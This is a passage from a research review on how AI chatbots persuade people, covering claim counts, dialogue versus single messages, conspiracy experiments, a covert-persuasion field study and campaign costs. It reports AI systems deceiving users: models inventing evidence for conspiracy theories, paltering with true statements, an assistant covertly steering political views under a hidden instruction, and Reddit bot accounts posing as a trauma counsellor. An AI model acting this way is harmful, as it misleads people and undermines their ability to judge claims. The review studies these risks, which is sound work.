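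The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Enjoyment and the sense of being understood fell by roughly half as much, but the AI seemed more human. Among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Confident wording did not explain the AI's lead. The models hedged less than people did, but they also used fewer emphatic words.

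The number of claims does not fully explain persuasion, however. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they made only four or five in total. The restricted AI made about twelve and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims had more effect, or the debaters also persuaded by other means.

Each additional claim also seems to persuade less. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If each further tripling added the same, a chatbot that argued for free buses for two hours, at the rate of those 14-minute conversations, would make nearly nine times as many claims but gain only about eight more points. That calculation goes far beyond the data and assumes that the chatbot never runs out of new claims. But it does suggest that, if this view is right, people should have less to fear from a long conversation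 than its length implies.

Measurements within a conversation also support the informing view. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) measured how far people accepted an argument after each of five turns. In the control condition, acceptance rose early and then did not increase significantly from one turn to the next. In two other conditions, a second AI agent in the dialogue was persuaded, and people's acceptance then jumped between the second and third turns. That jump is hard to explain on the informing view, because another listener's agreement adds little or no evidence.

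### One message or a conversation

A nine-minute chat contains far more text than a 200-word message. Its persuasive advantage could therefore come from the extra content or from the exchange itself, in which people raise objections and get answers.

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* came closer to separating these. Its participants were 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had explained why. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory with some of them over three rounds of dialogue. It sent others a single message tailored to their reasons, and a control group chatted about an unrelated topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may have contributed anywhere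 from nothing to about two-fifths of that effect.

In an earlier experiment with 1,290 believers, researchers removed other features one at a time. The standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them, it did much less to build rapport but still presented facts, and belief fell by 11.6 points. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Because that last instruction removed facts, cited sources and specific detail together, the experiment shows that evidence as a whole matters but not which part of it does.

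Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found even less benefit from interaction. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 tried to change participants' views on immigration or on the place of controversial topics in schools. It used a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the six-turn argument did not clearly beat the generic message. The interview, which offered no new information or arguments, was often the weakest of the four and had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration.

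The informing view can explain this pattern. The single messages and the six-turn arguments made much the same core points, so the conversation added little information, and the interview provided no facts. But Argyle and colleagues compared one-sentence summaries of GPT-4's arguments, which show a conversation's main point but not how much evidence it contained.

| Source | Effect of one message | Effect of conversation | Message as a share of conversation |
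|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 9.0 points | 67% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points | 66% |
| *Just the Facts*, GPT-5.2 | 10.3 points | 13.1 points | 79% |
| Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 2.5 to 4 points | about 2.5 to 4 points | no clear difference |

The last row may conflict with the others less than it seems to. In the British experiments, conversation increased the effect of a message by 41% to 52%. The same proportional gain on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be one or two points, which Argyle and colleagues might have missed because they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. They also deliberately kept their conversations to a few minutes at most, and they caution that longer or repeated exposure might work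 differently.

Together, these comparisons make it unlikely that a chatbot needs the intimacy of a long exchange to change someone's mind, since a single message produces most of the effect. They are much weaker evidence about whether a long exchange has an additional effect, because none of the conversations lasted close to two hours.

### Informed or outrun

Suppose the woman asks about free buses and gets a 294-word reply within a second. The reply takes her more than a minute to read and, at the rate in the debating experiment, contains about six checkable claims. Checking even one of them properly could take several minutes. If she ends up agreeing, she may have learned six relevant things, or she may have accepted the claims without evaluating them because there were too many.

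Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages with more claims are more persuasive, and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the effect. More claims may also make it more likely that a person encounters the one argument that matters to them. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and so be persuaded by the quantity of information without learning much from it.

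Slowing the AI down does not settle whether it persuades by informing, because the restriction changed two things at once. People received about a third as many claims, and they also had a minute and a half to think between messages. Either change should reduce persuasion. People also felt they had learned less from the restricted AI, but this does not settle the question either. In the same experiments, feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

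The comparison by people's knowledge of the issue is equally ambiguous. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. Well-informed people had less to learn, but they were also better able to object, and either could explain the smaller lead.

One result in *Just the Facts* counts against the idea that chatbots persuade by overwhelming people with information. When the researchers asked the model to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard dialogue, a difference well within the margin of error. If people were giving in because they couldn't keep up, the shorter replies should have been less persuasive.

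The same result counts against the idea that sheer volume persuades, since removing a third of the claims caused no apparent loss of persuasion. The researchers suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence rather than on the amount of it. Both conclusions need caution. The experiment could reliably detect only a loss of at least six or seven points, which is more than half the effect. The brief replies also still ran to about 200 words each, nearly four times the length of a debater's message, so they may have been too long for a reader to keep up with.

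Wu and colleagues found that longer dialogues and more information increased cognitive load and made people more inclined to stop using the chatbot, according to the review *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026). Another experiment in the review varied the length of AI explanations, some of which contained faulty reasoning. People caught the errors best when the explanations were of medium length. This is the clearest sign that long replies can impair scrutiny. Very short replies presumably give readers too little to find fault with. The experiment did not measure attitude change, so it does not show whether the missed errors would have persuaded anyone.

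Attitudes formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so how long the effects last is also evidence of how people were persuaded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers acknowledge that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to evaluate claims and argue back. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human one, which the follow-up did not find.

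The comparison is too imprecise to be strong evidence. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect, but the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a quarter. Because so little of either effect remained, a difference in how carefully people had thought would be hard to detect.

A sharper test would measure how much more persuasive strong arguments are than weak ones. This gap should shrink if large amounts of text work like the distraction in the 1976 tuition experiment, and grow if they work by informing people, because strong arguments would then gain the most. The experiments with debaters and conspiracy believers varied the amount, speed and kind of content the chatbot produced, but did not compare strong and weak arguments for the same position.

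### When the facts are false

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give the strongest reason to doubt that persuasive conversations always leave people knowing more. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it.

In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. People also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and said it gave them more new information. But large shifts were more common when the chatbot argued against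 a theory, which usually meant arguing for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Costello and colleagues conclude that this kind of persuasion works with anything that looks like a fact, because people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". The debating experiments support this. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of .05).

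This weakens the hopeful version of the second view, that people who talk to persuasive chatbots become better informed. It does less to weaken the claim that people are persuaded by what appear to be facts. It also gives the first view little support, because people accepted false claims in brief conversations, without hours of talk to lower their guard. Someone who has never studied the theory may be unable to spot an invented document, however alert they are. The woman has the same problem with the bus figure. Full attention might prompt her to ask where it came from, but if the chatbot invents a source too, she has to check outside the conversation.

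In the third experiment, the researchers tested a simple remedy by telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against conspiracy theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, while arguing for them raised it by just 4.6, roughly a third of the earlier effect. Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. The instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, reducing its effect to 64% of what it was without the instruction.

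In the fourth experiment, the researchers explicitly allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories, by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, against 41% for Claude and more than 80% for Gemini and Grok. People's beliefs afterwards depended heavily on how a developer had built the model, and much less on any ability to screen out falsehoods.

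After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they were told that the chatbot had misled them and its false claims were rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This fits the idea that people follow the evidence they are given, although learning of the deception may have moved them as much as the rebuttals did.

Accuracy protects people only partly, because true statements can mislead. When the standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot could mislead the woman in this way by describing every city where traffic fell after buses became free and leaving out the cities where it didn't.

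## The case that everyday use leaves opinions largely unmoved

In nearly all the experiments on chatbot persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen issue with a chatbot built to change their minds. Nobody arranges such conversations outside a study. Proponents of the third view accept the large laboratory effects, including Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters. But they argue that ordinary use seldom produces a persuasive conversation, and that weeks of familiarity with a chatbot do not by themselves make people easier to sway.

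On this view, free buses would most likely never come up in the two hours the woman spends planning her move. If they did, they would take up a sentence or two between talk of flats and school places, and her opinion of them would hardly change.

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. For a whole population, this means that

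average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it.

In a laboratory experiment, everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot talks to it. Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment in which the share of people who did so could vary, as it does in everyday life.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

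In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. The assistant stayed the same for 1,106 of them. In the stealth group of 1,422, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, or to argue a randomly chosen side if the person had no view. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one open argument about basic income with a separate chatbot in the final survey.

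Under the hidden instruction, the assistant had to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or automation, and then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. People in all three groups earned $4 for each week they met the ten-conversation target.

After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the assistant's side (95% confidence interval: 0 to 0.069), about a tenth of the 0.36 shift after the single open argument. On the question the researchers treated as a yes-or-no vote, the stealth effect was about one percentage point, indistinguishable from zero.

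The effect also did not clearly build up over time. Estimates from seven surveys during the eight weeks ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none differed reliably from zero. Each of those surveys had only one question about basic income, while the final survey had three, so the earlier ones measured opinion somewhat less precisely.

### Few openings, short remarks

People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each during the experiment. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them and clearly argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned.

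Basic income was a favourable choice of subject because it connects to everyday talk about money and work, which made up 4.5% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite figures for Claude from late September 2026, some weeks before the American midterm elections, when about 0.5% of conversations in the United States concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

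These figures are shares of conversations, though, and each person has many. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75% of the Claude conversations. At that rate, someone with 65 conversations would have nearly four on these subjects. A company that wanted to shift its users' general political outlook slightly would therefore have more chances to do so than one pushing a single policy. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would also have more biased answers to find.

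How much did the remarks move the people who received them? A classifier found that 44.4% of the stealth group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, compared with under 1% in the other groups. If the whole effect came from those people, then

0.034 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations per person reached.

The researchers' own estimate is 0.068, with an interval from zero to 0.136. It is lower because they included only people who answered the final survey, and in that group the instruction added 51 percentage points to the share of people reached.

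The division assumes that the hidden instruction affected attitudes only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If hedged or neutral mentions also had an effect, the total effect should be spread over the 60% of the group who saw any mention, which gives less than 0.06 per person. The division also assumes that the instruction did not stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard, which is fairly safe because hardly anyone heard one without it. The result describes only the people reached, who may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else.

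The remarks had less effect than the open argument partly because they reached only 51% of people and partly because they were less persuasive. If they had been as persuasive as the open argument, reaching 51% of people would have produced an effect of about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the remarks cut it by a further factor of five. Limited reach would probably matter more in ordinary use, because nobody pays people to keep chatting or places economics stories in front of them.

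Some of that weakness may be due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open argument immediately, while days or weeks could pass between a stealth remark and the final survey. Among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14. Over a seven-day window, it was 0.087. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own use of the service determined who was in these groups.

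An earlier test on the same service helps to separate the effect of brevity from that of concealment. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Hidden instructions made it argue to some participants that social media benefits mental health and give others a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically reliable.

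| What people received | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Stealth remarks, averaged over the whole group | 0.034 |
| Stealth remarks, per person reached | 0.068 |
| Stealth remarks, per person reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Hidden one-sided argument in an assigned discussion of social media | 0.17 |
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 |

The comparison is rough, because social media is a different issue and the control there was a balanced discussion. But it suggests that an assistant can hide its purpose and still persuade, as long as the conversation is about the issue. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. This fits the view that chatbots persuade by giving people information.

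More remarks did not produce more persuasion, however. The researchers used each person's chats from the first four weeks to predict how many chances the assistant would have to make a persuasive remark. The third of participants with the most predicted chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger. Perhaps a second remark added little because it repeated the first. People who often discuss money and work may also have firmer opinions about basic income.

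### Two readings of the experiment

Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion by chatbots may be weaker than many people fear. They chose an issue on which few Americans hold fixed opinions, let participants get used to the assistant, paid them to use it and then steered them toward economic topics. Real conditions would mostly be less favourable to persuasion. Opinions moved by 0.060 standard deviations among participants who had trusted the service beforehand and by 0.021 among the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

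A company could try to get a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, the stealth group was 0.13 standard deviations more inclined than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 less willing to keep using it. They did not send significantly fewer messages, so the only evidence that the company would lose business is what users said they would do. When the assistant argued openly, people's sense of being persuaded rose by 1.55 standard deviations, but they still changed their minds.

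On the other reading, the experiment barely tests whether absorption lowers resistance to persuasion. Participants sent an average of about five messages per conversation before the stealth phase, a much shorter exchange than two hours of planning a move, and the researchers did not measure how absorbed anyone was. They also designed the remarks to be incidental, so the experiment did not test the effect of an assistant spending an hour making the case for basic income to an engrossed user.

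The study also tested familiarity only partly. A chatbot in the survey made the open argument, so it is unknown how people would have responded if the assistant they had used for twelve weeks had openly made the same case. Everyone had used the service for those twelve weeks, so there was no comparison group of people new to it. Most of the use was practical, so the study doesn't cover the emotional attachment that some people form to AI companions.

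The experiment counts against the idea that familiarity alone makes people accept whatever an assistant says in passing. If twelve weeks of use had made a passing remark as persuasive as an open argument, the effect would have been about five times larger. This suggests that one remark about buses would do little to change what the woman planning her move thinks of free buses. She might still believe the traffic figure, though. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes to a policy, not whether people noticed a bad claim, and someone can absorb a false statistic without changing their mind about the policy it supports.

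### The price of a persuaded voter

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, expects this to limit good uses as well as bad ones. A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, for example, can only help believers who are willing to talk to it.

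The first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained some five weeks later. A second experiment, with a newer Claude model and real campaign advertisements on three issues, also found no consistent advantage for the chatbot.

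Chen and colleagues then worked out what each method would cost in a campaign. Political practitioners told them that unskippable YouTube advertisements cost about $50 per thousand views, or five cents a view. They assumed that only 1% of the lasting five-point effect would survive outside the laboratory, so that one view in 2,000 would win a vote, at a cost of about $100 per vote.

For the chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 on the ads and got 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each including computing. If each conversation had the full five-point effect, 20 conversations would win one vote, for about $74. Paying people a dollar to chat lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting on Prolific, a paid-survey website, lowered it to $48.

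The chatbot looks cheaper largely because of the discount. The researchers cut the advertisement's laboratory effect to 1% of its size but did not reduce the chatbot's. They did this deliberately to set a bound, and they acknowledge that it may favor the chatbot. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. At the median, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost per vote to between roughly $340 and $530.

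An equal discount is probably too harsh, because people who choose to chat are paying attention, while people waiting for a video to start may not be. But applying no discount is hard to defend after the field experiment. Better models could lower the cost of each vote, which would halve if a chatbot became twice as persuasive.

The chatbot also attracted few users. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, and that a month on YouTube would reach 42 million people and yield about 21,000. The chatbot's total is larger, but it again assumes that the chatbot would be as persuasive as it was in the laboratory.

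### Searching for effects in an election

The 2026 midterm elections offered a chance to look for such effects. CBS News's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the texting business expected AI to transform campaigns, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve.

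Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign that campaigns' use of AI persuaded voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. Tadepalli adds that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the campaigns' spending on AI-generated advertisements, which came to at least $187 million. If the advertisements had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

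The reply rate is useful evidence that attention is scarce, but the polling argument is much weaker. People watch or ignore advertisements made with AI as they do any others, and Republicans might have done worse without theirs. Polls are also wrong for many other reasons. Even if every voter who replied to a text had moved by the five points that Chen and colleagues measured, support among all targeted voters would have risen by less than a tenth of a point, which is too small to detect in any election result.

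Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many faked engagement by replying to their own posts. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and they mostly show how hard it is for unknown accounts to find an audience, so they are weak evidence about people who are already using a chatbot.

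Linch (2026) partly answers the sceptics in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an October 2026 article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch shares their doubt about real-world effects, and puts more weight on the apparent absence of such effects than on experiments the article calls contrived. But Linch also argues that experiments can understate what chatbots can do, because researchers observe ethical limits that a real manipulator would ignore.

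Researchers in Zurich covertly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anonymous accounts run by GPT-4o reached about the 98th percentile of human users at changing minds. When OpenAI had paid raters judge the model's arguments, it had reached only about the 78th. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash, and the two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

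The test took place outside the laboratory, but the scarcity that Velez and colleagues found was not an obstacle, because the people on that forum had chosen the subject and asked for the argument. A chatbot user who types "are free buses a good idea?" has done the same.

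## Do people argue back less with a chatbot?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether free buses are a good idea can dispute the answer. If absorption weakens resistance to persuasion, people should dispute less as they become absorbed in a conversation. But they might also argue little from the first message because they are talking to a machine. In that case, few objections after two hours would not show that their resistance had weakened.

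### No point in arguing

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and S. Jung compared how people argue with an AI and with a person. According to Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial view.

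People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly than people who thought they were talking to a person. They used fewer negations, fewer contrasting words such as "but" and "however", and fewer statements defending their own position. They also moved further toward the opposing view. Tomaino gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The model also had instructions to present itself as a person or as an AI, so its wording may have differed a little between the two groups.

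Tomaino and Jung think people argue partly for the satisfaction of changing someone's mind, and that people see little chance of doing so with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. People who don't argue also miss a chance to strengthen their own view, because arguing can lead them to find new reasons for it. For example, someone defending morning exercise might reply that it is easier to get motivated then.

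Three variations support this account. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer. The second variation is probably the strongest evidence. Learning that an AI can be persuaded might make it seem less sure of its facts, which could weaken its influence even if participants didn't argue more, but a goal of persuading one's partner has no obvious effect of that kind.

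The result for one-way messages suggests that the AI label did not make the arguments themselves more convincing. However, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Lu and Tormala found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when they thought an AI had written them. People considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. Some of the advantage in conversations could therefore come from lower suspicion, which would also make people argue back less.

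People can also argue less without scrutinizing less. A preference for morning exercise is hardly a belief that someone could exploit with a false claim, and people who stop defending it may be listening more carefully to the other side. If so, the argument-quality gap (how much more strong arguments persuade than weak ones) should widen, but it should narrow if they are just accepting claims without examining them. Tomaino's account of the experiments includes no comparison of strong and weak arguments, so either is possible.

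This research suggests that the woman planning her move might not question the bus figure in the first minute, before she is absorbed in the conversation. A long conversation could even make her more argumentative. If the chatbot has accepted her corrections about rents and moving dates all evening, she has learned that it can change its position and may think it worthwhile to object. But this depends on the chatbot accepting corrections. In a study described by MIT Sloan, consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions on a business case, and it defended its original answer more strongly as they pushed harder.

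### When the label makes no difference

An earlier experiment found no advantage in telling participants that they were talking to an AI rather than "an expert". In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people. About half believed a conspiracy theory, and the rest held some other belief that most experts would reject. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human tone.

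After two rounds of conversation, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference, and a statistical comparison favoured a model without them by about 518,000 to 1. Those odds cover six effects, because the label and tone could also have worked in combination with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly, the odds are about 9 to 1 for each effect, which is still good evidence but much weaker.

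Not everyone believed the "expert" label. In comments afterwards, 45% of the participants given it clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding the suspicious participants did not change the result. More people also dropped out when told their partner was an expert (47.5%) than when told it was an AI (42.7%), and the most argumentative may have been the first to leave. But the labels still made no difference when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as not having changed their minds.

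Boissin and colleagues also compared what people wrote. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but did not differ significantly in their use of the connecting words that build an argument. If arguing back protects people from persuasion, and the AI label didn't affect how much they argued, it should not have affected persuasion either. The conflict with Tomaino and Jung is therefore mainly about whether the label changes how much people argue.

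One reason could be who the supposed human was. Tomaino and Jung's participants thought they were talking to someone like themselves, whom they might persuade. An expert who has come to correct a mistaken belief may seem about as hard to persuade as a machine. The conversations also had only two rounds, which left little time for an argument to develop.

A newer experiment makes the first of these explanations less convincing. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) told people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 that they were talking either to an AI or to a person, described as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. On that explanation, people should have argued less with the AI, because a student should seem easier to win over. They argued more with the AI, though the difference was not significant.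 Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they were told they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they were told it was a person.

| Experiment | Subject | Supposed human partner | Arguing with "AI" compared with "human" | Persuasion by "AI" compared with "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino and Jung, as described by Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | Less | More |
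| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | An expert | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | No clear difference | Less |

The advantage of the human label in the COVID-19 experiment may be exaggerated. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of those given that label. Those who remained had believed a false cover story, so they may have been more trusting in general. They resembled the excluded participants in age, education and initial belief, but may still have differed in trust.

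Ballot and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as a greater threat to their freedom to decide. They suggest that people have become more wary of chatbots, especially about health. The AI label may therefore give people less reason to argue but also make them suspicious. Hardly anyone suspects a hidden agenda behind advice on when to exercise, so the first effect could be stronger there. With COVID-19, suspicion could cancel or outweigh it. If so, the effect of telling people that they are talking to an AI on their resistance would vary with the topic.

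### A friendly manner and a wrong answer

Arguing less matters most when the chatbot is wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent one prompt from a prepared list. The replies all contained incorrect information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, but some were more conversational than others. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when it was blatantly wrong.

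Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Their participants exchanged only one message with the assistant, so a friendly manner can make people more likely to accept a bad claim even without a long conversation. A cheerful remark about the woman's new city might alone make the bus figure more believable.

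The experiment doesn't show that people became worse at telling good answers from bad ones. A conversational style might make correct answers more credible by the same amount as incorrect ones, which would leave the gap between them unchanged. Testing this would require giving some participants accurate information in each style.

Boissin and colleagues, by contrast, found that a more human tone did not make GPT-4o more persuasive. Their participants already had a belief to compare with the evidence, and the chatbot responded to the reasons they gave for it. Someone who asks a single question about cancer treatment may have little besides the manner of the reply to judge it by. Petty and Cacioppo's theory would predict this difference, since people rely more on cues such as tone when they cannot judge the arguments.

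Some versions of the assistant offered a way to verify its answer, and nearly half of the participants who had the option used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button; a small warning icon did not lower it. People who clicked may have been more doubtful to begin with, so checking may not fully explain their lower trust. Still, many users of a chatty assistant were willing to question it when doing so took one click.

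### How committed believers push back

People with a strong belief to defend can be far more combative. In a 2024 experiment, a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories that they had named themselves. Brown and colleagues analyzed public transcripts from the experiment and found that resistance was central to the conversations of those most invested in a theory. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on this analysis.

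Some of these participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another complained that it took anything written down as the truth. A third would not accept official government sources as proof of transparency. Wardle and colleagues call the first two responses negative anthropomorphism, which means attributing unfavourable human qualities to a machine and rejecting its arguments because of them.

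This is discounting the source, and it takes much less work than counterarguing because a believer who decides that the chatbot is gullible doesn't have to find a flaw in any particular claim. But the believer then rejects true claims along with false ones. If the woman told the chatbot that it believes everything it reads, she would have as much reason to doubt a correct figure for the average rent as to doubt the bus figure.

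These believers also complicate Tomaino and Jung's account, because they thought the chatbot was stubbornly wrong and told it so anyway. Perhaps commitment to a belief gives people a reason to argue that they don't have when the subject is exercise. The believers may also have been defending themselves rather than trying to persuade the chatbot.

Transcripts alone can't show whether dismissing the chatbot helped anyone keep their belief. People who were never going to change their minds may have been more likely to insult it. Wardle and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how people think of an AI system before and during a conversation, which would show whether contempt for the chatbot comes before the resistance or results from the argument.

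### Acceptance from one turn to the next

Comparing labels or styles shows who argues less, but not whether people argue less as a conversation goes on. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* comes closer, reporting that acceptance of a chatbot's case rose early in a five-turn dialogue and then levelled off. For the study, Rikuo Sasaki and Michimasa Inaba recruited 480 people in Japan and had GPT-4.1 encourage them to eat regular or balanced meals.

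Participants rated their acceptance after the dialogue had ended, by rereading each of their messages and judging whether they had been persuaded when they wrote it. Someone who knows they ended up agreeing may remember the shift as steadier than it was. Participants also had little reason to resist, because the chatbot chose a habit on which they had rated themselves poorly, and most people already know that balanced meals are good for them. If they had few objections at the start, a decline in objections can't explain the early rise in acceptance.

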